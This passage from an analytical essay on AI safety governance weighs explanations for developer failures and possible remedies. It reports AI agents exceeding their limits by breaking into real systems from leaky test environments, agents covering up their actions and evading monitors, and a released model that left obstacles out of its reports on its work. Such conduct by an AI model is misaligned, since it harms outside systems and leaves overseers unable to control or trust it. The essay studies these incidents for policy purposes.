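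There was drift here too, because the checks had been falling behind before anyone ordered the freeze. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic recognised the strain on the system and put resources into repairing it, as a rational operator should. However, it published this account a month after admitting that its models had broken into real systems, when it had good reason to show how careful it had been.

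### What the race explains

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the policy Anthropic adopted in February, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This condition resembles a result in the race model of Armstrong and his colleagues. When two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety in equilibrium equals its lead, up to complete safety at a lead of 1. A team with no lead takes no precautions, because slowing down alone would let its rival win. Anthropic's policy follows the same reasoning but is less extreme.

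Barkett and colleagues expected drifting developers to loosen their policies after competitors' moves, and by that test this change looks like drift. But Anthropic rewrote a published policy openly, so the change is hard to describe as gradual or unchosen. In place of the pledge, the company relies partly on the published goals for security, safeguards and alignment in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, where it also says that it must improve its preparedness "quickly and dramatically". Missing a published goal may embarrass a company, but it does not by itself stop a training run.

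The race model also explains why developers ask for a slowdown that none of them will sustain alone. Anthropic distinguishes between a company that puts its own safety ahead of speed and an industry that agrees on a pace. For the industry, it wants "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The mechanism has to be lawful because competition law may forbid rivals to agree on how fast they develop products, and verifiable because no developer will slow down if it can't check that the others have. Armstrong and colleagues suggested an agreement of this kind.

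An agreement between American companies would still leave them with foreign rivals. In a statement on AI policy, Anthropic calls America and its democratic allies' lead "tenuous" and supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. It also wants governments to have a way to slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. Altman has said that getting safety right matters more than "any company's momentum", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

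Such statements are weak evidence, because a company gives up nothing by asking for coordination until someone agrees to it. A company that is ahead may even benefit from an agreement that keeps everyone in place. OpenAI and Anthropic gave stronger evidence in the summer, when each paused some of its work without any promise from the other. The simple race model predicts less caution than that, because the only harm it includes is a disaster that ruins every team equally. A smaller failure mainly hurts the developer responsible, through investigations, lawsuits and lost customers. Developers therefore have a private reason to prevent escapes, just as reactor owners have one to prevent outages, but perhaps too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

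The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra can be read the same way. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Both faults could be dangerous, but they would also annoy business customers who want reliable work. OpenAI gave up a release, and perhaps lost some sales to rivals, for a partly commercial benefit.

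### Mistakes that gave nobody an advantage

Rivalry is a poor explanation for the incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests run by an outside organisation. Someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told it was not. Anthropic had removed the models' usual safeguards for the tests and was relying mainly on the environment being set up correctly.

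Skipping a check on that connection saved almost no time. If the check takes an hour and the tests run for a week, it slows them by about 0.6 per cent, which is too little to decide a race between developers. Anthropic had also shown that it would spend money on security by reassigning 150 engineers that year. The company says this effort missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The people involved had limited attention, and they overlooked this danger while working hard on the ones they had in mind.

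Anthropic also could not have responded to the cost of incidents it didn't know about. It looked for them only after OpenAI disclosed its own in July. Before that, it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. If three records contain an incident and a reviewer reads a random 10 per cent of all the records, there is a 73 per cent chance that the reviewer sees none of the three. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a separate, previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses.

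Meta and Google also had incidents during misconfigured tests, and the outside tester Irregular was named in both cases. A tester that serves several developers can become a common-cause failure if it repeats a mistake in every environment it builds. Each developer might reasonably trust a specialist, and none would see that the others were exposed to the same mistake. Anthropic now asks its testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to tell the model what it may not touch, and to watch the test as it runs. These steps take little effort, so it is more likely that people had overlooked them than that they had considered and rejected them.

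### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

The delay in telling Australia about another incident is harder to classify. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through old tests, but the company did not write to the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had notified Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection.

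Delaying disclosure by another four weeks did nothing to speed up OpenAI's research, but it might have spared the company embarrassment, since it was about to publish its report on Hugging Face and release Astra. American law gave it little reason to disclose sooner. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth 2026) explains that new laws in California and New York require developers to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says that an earlier version would have covered the Hugging Face breach and that OpenAI was among those who lobbied for the weaker one. If he is right, OpenAI did respond to the prospect of mandatory disclosure, by lobbying to narrow the requirement.

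A company that had decided to hide the incident would not have written at all, and the form of the message suggests that OpenAI was following a routine. It sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an address where members of the public report weaknesses, as security researchers do when they find a flaw in somebody else's website. But OpenAI's own agent had already used the flaw to get in, so the standard procedure badly understated what had happened. The agency was also following a routine. It checked the inbox daily, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

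OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a third explanation to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted more facts before it got in touch, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". His explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's email offered only a briefing and some evidence, which it could have offered in August. Internal messages from those four weeks would show whether staff were checking facts, waiting for approval or worrying about publicity, but the documents Australia released mainly show what its own officials received and did.

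Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future, and said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This is a large change from sending one email to a public inbox, and it came after the prime minister publicly criticised the company. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has notified parties immediately, as promised, unless they know when it discovered each incident.

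### After training resumed

By the time OpenAI explained why it had restarted training, outside evaluators had found several more flaws in its internal systems. METR and Redwood Research discovered them in a pilot review earlier in the year and reported them on 22 October. Agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations had not verified this. The next day OpenAI said that its own tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The evaluators' findings and OpenAI's may both be true, since the evaluators reviewed an earlier version of the system, but the public has only OpenAI's account of the current version.

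Later in October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also reaches the Critical level for hacking, to paying ChatGPT users and software developers. Signs of this level had helped to stop training in August, but OpenAI was now selling a model that had reached it for half the price of the previous Terra. This is not necessarily drift, because the framework calls for a halt only until adequate safeguards exist, and OpenAI says Terra has the protections it built for Astra. It would become drift if later models were still rated Critical but had weaker protections.

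The successor to the shelved model is a better test of whether OpenAI has kept its standards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading and while OpenAI was itself raising money. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the software that monitors its reasoning, a safeguard that OpenAI had spent heavily to extend in August.

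OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work to users. The published comparison is between the new model and GPT-6 Astra, so the new model may still be better than GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may also have judged that its other safeguards made the fault tolerable. But after the GPT-4o update, it had promised to treat unreliable or deceptive behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch. None of its launch tests measured the problem in 2025, but when it released the new model in November 2026, it knew about the fault from its tests.

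## Can the explanations be told apart, and does it matter for remedies?

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it knew that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles when reporting its work. Executives may have weighed that fault against the sales they would lose by waiting. Reviewers may have compared each test result with a fixed threshold and found that the model passed. Or staff may have got used to such faults because earlier models had them and nothing terrible had followed. All three explanations fit what the public knows, but they call for different remedies. A larger penalty could change how executives weigh the fault against lost sales, but it would do little to fix a badly chosen threshold until somebody thought to examine it.

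### Why the same facts fit every view

If the release is the only evidence that OpenAI puts revenue ahead of candour, that priority can't be used to explain the release. The explanation needs separate evidence, such as what the company gave up on an earlier occasion.

Investigators also study failures far more often than uneventful work. Kroll and colleagues list conditions that precede disasters, including a culture of "no bad news", permanent rush work, weak internal controls and short-term financial thinking, and say these conditions are widespread in the information technology sector. If so, an investigator will find them at almost any company that has an accident, but also at companies that have none.

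Suppose that 900 of 1,000 software projects run under heavy deadline pressure, and that 1 per cent of projects have a serious accident whether or not they are under pressure. Nine of the ten accidents will then happen under pressure, even though pressure adds no risk. Of the 990 projects without an accident, 891, also 90 per cent, were under pressure too. If pressure doubled the risk, about 95 per cent of accidents would happen under it, but ten accidents are too few to reliably tell 95 per cent from 90.

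Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Kroll and colleagues believe that people knew about the hazards behind famous disasters, but they also think analysts should generally assume that people acted in good faith on the information they had. Both can be true if the people who knew about the hazards were not the ones making the decisions. To find out how clear a warning was, researchers could give experienced engineers the warnings from 20 projects, one of which ended in disaster, without saying how any project ended. If the engineers picked out the disaster only about 1 time in 20, they would do no better than chance.

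A near miss is also ambiguous, because it can look like a safeguard that worked or like luck. METR (2026), the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, had two security incidents of its own that year. In March, attackers stole a key and used it to run up charges on public AI models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems but failed to get internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. Although the incidents did little harm, METR treated both as near misses and spent more on security. Another organisation might have taken the failed attempt in May as proof that its defences were good.

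Counting escapes rarely settles the matter, because a small number of them, like the shuttle's 24 safe flights, is consistent with both a strong safeguard and a weak one.

### When two clues cancel

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a company's leaders accepted a risk knowingly or overlooked it, and starts out thinking the two equally likely. She finds an email in which an executive rejects a safety warning because acting on it would delay a launch. She also finds that the leaders never heard about an important alert. Her invented estimates of how often each clue would turn up are:

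| Clue | If leaders accepted the risk | If leaders overlooked it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning refused for the sake of a deadline | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Leaders unaware of an alert | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The refused warning multiplies the odds of knowing acceptance by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, which raises the probability of knowing acceptance from 50 to 71 per cent. The missed alert multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Since 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, she is back at 50 per cent. The public evidence about OpenAI is mixed in roughly this way. Executives reportedly refused more monitoring to save time, and leaders apparently didn't know about the agents' message board.

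But the two clues cancel only if they are independent under each explanation. Staff who have seen an executive reject one warning may stop passing on others, in which case the refusal helps explain why the leaders missed the alert. Suppose that, after a refusal, leaders who accept risks have a 0.4 chance of missing the alert instead of 0.2, while leaders who overlook risks still have a 0.5 chance. The odds of knowing acceptance are then 2.5 × 0.8, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67 per cent.

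With more clues of the same sort, she would still be arguing about such details. A written estimate of the danger, dated before the decision, would help much more. If such a document turns up in 30 per cent of cases of knowing acceptance and 2 per cent of oversights, finding one raises the probability of knowing acceptance from 50 to 94 per cent. Failing to find one lowers it only to about 42 per cent, because people who take a risk knowingly often don't write it down.

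### What each view predicts

The views are easier to separate across many decisions than within one accident, because they imply different patterns:

| Evidence | Deliberate choice | Routine | System structure | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Records of trade-offs** | Somebody estimated the risk and approved it | Staff cited a procedure and made no estimate | Nobody had considered the combination that failed | People approved a series of small steps, citing earlier successes |
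| **Response to penalties** | Prompt, and strongest where the operator has most to lose | Slow, until somebody rewrites the procedure | Little change in daily work, though owners may build differently | Brief care, then a gradual return to old habits |
| **Repeat failures** | Rare once failures cost more than prevention | The same failure whenever the same situation returns | New combinations of faults | The same standard slips again after a quiet period |
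| **Similar organisations** | Differ according to what each stands to lose | Differ according to their procedures | Have similar accidents if their systems are similar | Differ according to pressure and time since the last scare |

Some of these predictions overlap. A company that knowingly accepts a risk will also repeat a failure if the penalty is still too small. A researcher would therefore need evidence from more than one row to tell the explanations apart.

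A count of incidents is useful only alongside a count of the tasks that went normally. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover up what the agents had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their internal models. The total shows that such behaviour has happened repeatedly, but 44 incidents in 10,000 tasks would be a far higher rate than 44 in a billion.

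In September 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped and done something unauthorised. To test for drift, he would also need to know who reviewed each incident, what they decided, and whether they cited earlier harmless escapes.

Similar tests at different companies would also help. The review that METR and Redwood Research reported in October found flaws in OpenAI's systems. METR (2026) also lists a March review in which an employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found new vulnerabilities. Two reviews are too few to identify the cause, but if many found the same flaws at companies with different policies, the technology would be a more likely cause than any one company's habits.

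The best evidence on penalties would come from a rule that applied to some developers before others for reasons unrelated to their safety, as the Texas bond rule did with drillers. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so one unusual company could determine the result.

### Remedies that backfire

Liability and deterrence work by changing somebody's calculation, so they suit an operator that saw a danger and thought it worth running. Independent safety staff who can stop work, reporting without blame, audits, and slower or more loosely coupled systems can help even when nobody has weighed the danger correctly. A regulator who doesn't know which kind of operator it faces has to consider how badly each remedy does in the wrong case. Suppose the effects on the number of accidents are:

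| Remedy | If operators accept risks knowingly | If operators overlook risks |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier penalties | 60% fewer | 10% more |
| Audits | 20% fewer | 50% fewer |

Penalties are then the better choice only if the probability of knowing acceptance is above 60 per cent. A regulator who had seen only the refused warning would estimate that probability at 71 per cent and choose penalties. After learning about the missed alert, the regulator would lower the estimate to 50 per cent and choose audits, unless the refusal helped to explain the missed alert. In that case the estimate would be 67 per cent, and the regulator would still choose penalties. The choice of remedy can therefore depend heavily on the diagnosis, even when the evidence changes the diagnosis only slightly.

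Heavier penalties could cause more accidents by discouraging companies from reporting faults. Suppose a company finds a fault that outsiders cannot see. Reporting it brings a fine of $5 million, while hiding it carries a 10 per cent chance of being caught and fined $20 million, an expected cost of $2 million. The company expects to save $3 million by hiding the fault, and if the regulator doubles both fines, it expects to save $6 million. Dropping the fine for reported faults while keeping it for hidden ones would reverse the incentive.

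Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* quotes Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, as saying that the worst scenario would be AI companies hiding vulnerabilities because a report might automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker suggests learning from product recalls, where companies need a reason to disclose defects and should face consequences if they don't act on them. These are expert opinions rather than measurements, but officers at Malmstrom cheated on tests for a similar reason, to keep their scores from hurting their careers.

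A company that hides a fault in this way is acting rationally. It may still have overlooked the danger that led to the fault, since people can think carefully about fines and very little about a test environment. Penalties can therefore affect what a company reports without affecting how carefully it works.

Reporting without blame has the opposite weakness. If a report protects a company from any fine, an amoral calculator will skip a $2 million safety check, report the omission, and skip the check again the next year. The protection should cover the employee who speaks up, and perhaps the company's first report, but not a company that leaves the fault unrepaired.

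Kroll and colleagues want senior posts for safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons", their name for extremely critical thinkers. Such people are most useful when everyone else has got used to a danger. But if leaders have already decided to take the risk, they can appoint somebody agreeable, and a safety chief who never stops anything may still reassure customers and regulators.

Slowing a system down, or making it easier to stop, addresses tight coupling. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Buie-Moltz explains that it would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow or shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. This would help if an agent acted too fast or resisted control. But OpenAI's staff discussed in June whether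 to stop the test and decided they didn't need to. Either they lacked a good enough reason to stop or they didn't recognise the one they had, and a better switch would not have fixed either problem.

### Audits and investigations

An audit works best on an organisation that is honest but mistaken about itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed that independent experts check the leading developers' safety claims using non-public information. Auditors would look at training processes and governance records, interview staff, and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Covering internal models matters because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one OpenAI never meant to release.

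Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which would give auditors more access to private information and make them less reliant on the company's word. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at level 4, and Brundage and colleagues say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. For now, then, audits are much better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate deception.

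They would also let an audit's conclusions expire when its assumptions stop being true, and start a new review after a major release or a serious incident. This is a sensible protection against drift, as long as auditors compare the company's practice with its original standard. An auditor who compares each year only with the year before could approve ten small relaxations without noticing their combined effect.

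Kroll and colleagues are more sceptical, counting audits that focus on models among the "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" that people perform without asking whether they make anything safer. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger and suggest a separate body to supervise auditors, along with rules to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They would also protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith, without letting developers escape liability. Combining supervision, protection and liability makes sense when nobody knows whether a developer's next failure will result from a gamble or an oversight.

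Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports. Requiring audits by law takes away a company's choice about whether to have one, but it does much less good if the company can still decide what the auditors see.

METR proposes that developers log incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's planned repairs would fix the cause. They would need to run the models, read complete records, search the training data and interview staff. METR accepts that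 a full investigation could take months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner from a narrower investigation.

METR's own inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this. The investigators could not run the research prototype, which OpenAI had locked away even from its own researchers, and they did not examine the company's planned remedies. Even a full investigation under METR's plan would focus on why agents misbehaved. To learn why managers let the tests continue, investigators would also have to read the managers' messages from before the breach.

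OpenAI has little reason to hand those over voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, say that, to their knowledge, everyone who examined the breach did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with specialists such as METR. These powers could backfire, because employees who expect investigators to read their messages may stop writing down their doubts. Investigators could reduce that risk by using such messages to find causes, not to punish the people who wrote them.

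### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Domestic regulators can combine several remedies, but governments facing a rival state have fewer to choose from. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on deterrence. They expect states to compete for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and to fear that whoever gets it first will dominate the rest. They also expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for it before the project succeeds. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

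Under MAIM, a state that expects sabotage has less reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on an escalation ladder, from spying through covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes, so that nobody mistakes a limited step for the start of a war. They also recommend inspections and say the arrangement requires that only rational actors hold dangerous AI capabilities.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He puts the chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence at 70 per cent. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it sabotages American projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months. If it does so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States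 backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent.

Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker and admits that this fits the United States less well, because private companies make many of the key decisions. He thinks the simplification becomes more reasonable once Chinese sabotage draws in the American government. But deterrence is supposed to work before that point, while the companies are still deciding for themselves. A president who wanted to back down would have to know what several companies were doing and make all of them stop.

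The rival's information is just as doubtful. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Suppose 1 in 100 of the projects a spy agency examines is a real bid, and the agency raises an alarm over 90 per cent of real bids and 5 per cent of harmless projects. Only about 15 per cent of its alarms would then be about real bids, so a government that sabotaged a project after every alarm would usually sabotage a harmless one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM can slow development without escalation only if the main decision-makers believe there is a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation.

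An accident at an AI company could also look like a deliberate first step up the escalation ladder. OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible for the attack only after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. If an escaped American agent broke into a Chinese developer's systems, US officials could truthfully deny ordering it, but Chinese officials would have little reason to believe them.

The best reply to the organisational objection in Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) is that MAIM doesn't need unusually far-sighted leaders. Intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and military cyber units prepare to disrupt it because this is "their mandate even in low-stakes situations", so routines would produce the threat of sabotage even if no leader had thought it through. Hendrycks and Khoja add that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any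 race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that nuclear deterrence has worked although reality strained its assumptions too.

The point about routines gives good reason to expect that states would prepare to sabotage each other, but weaker reason to expect that they would do it well. A cyber unit can prepare an attack out of habit, but keeping to an escalation ladder means stopping at the right step and noticing when the other side has stopped. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted restraint, but their forces still launched a test missile and shot down a plane without either leader having decided on it.

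Hendrycks and Khoja are right that critics should compare MAIM with an unmanaged race rather than with a world free of danger. By that standard, agreed inspections and clear warnings would probably help. The threat of sabotage is harder to defend because it helps most when leaders are well informed and in control, and does the most harm when they lack good information or control.

Some strategists favour measures that depend less on a rival's judgement. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to discourage conflict and avoid disruption. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience would limit the damage if a rival misread the evidence or a company lost control of an agent. Restraint,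 like MAIM, works only if each government can control its own developers.
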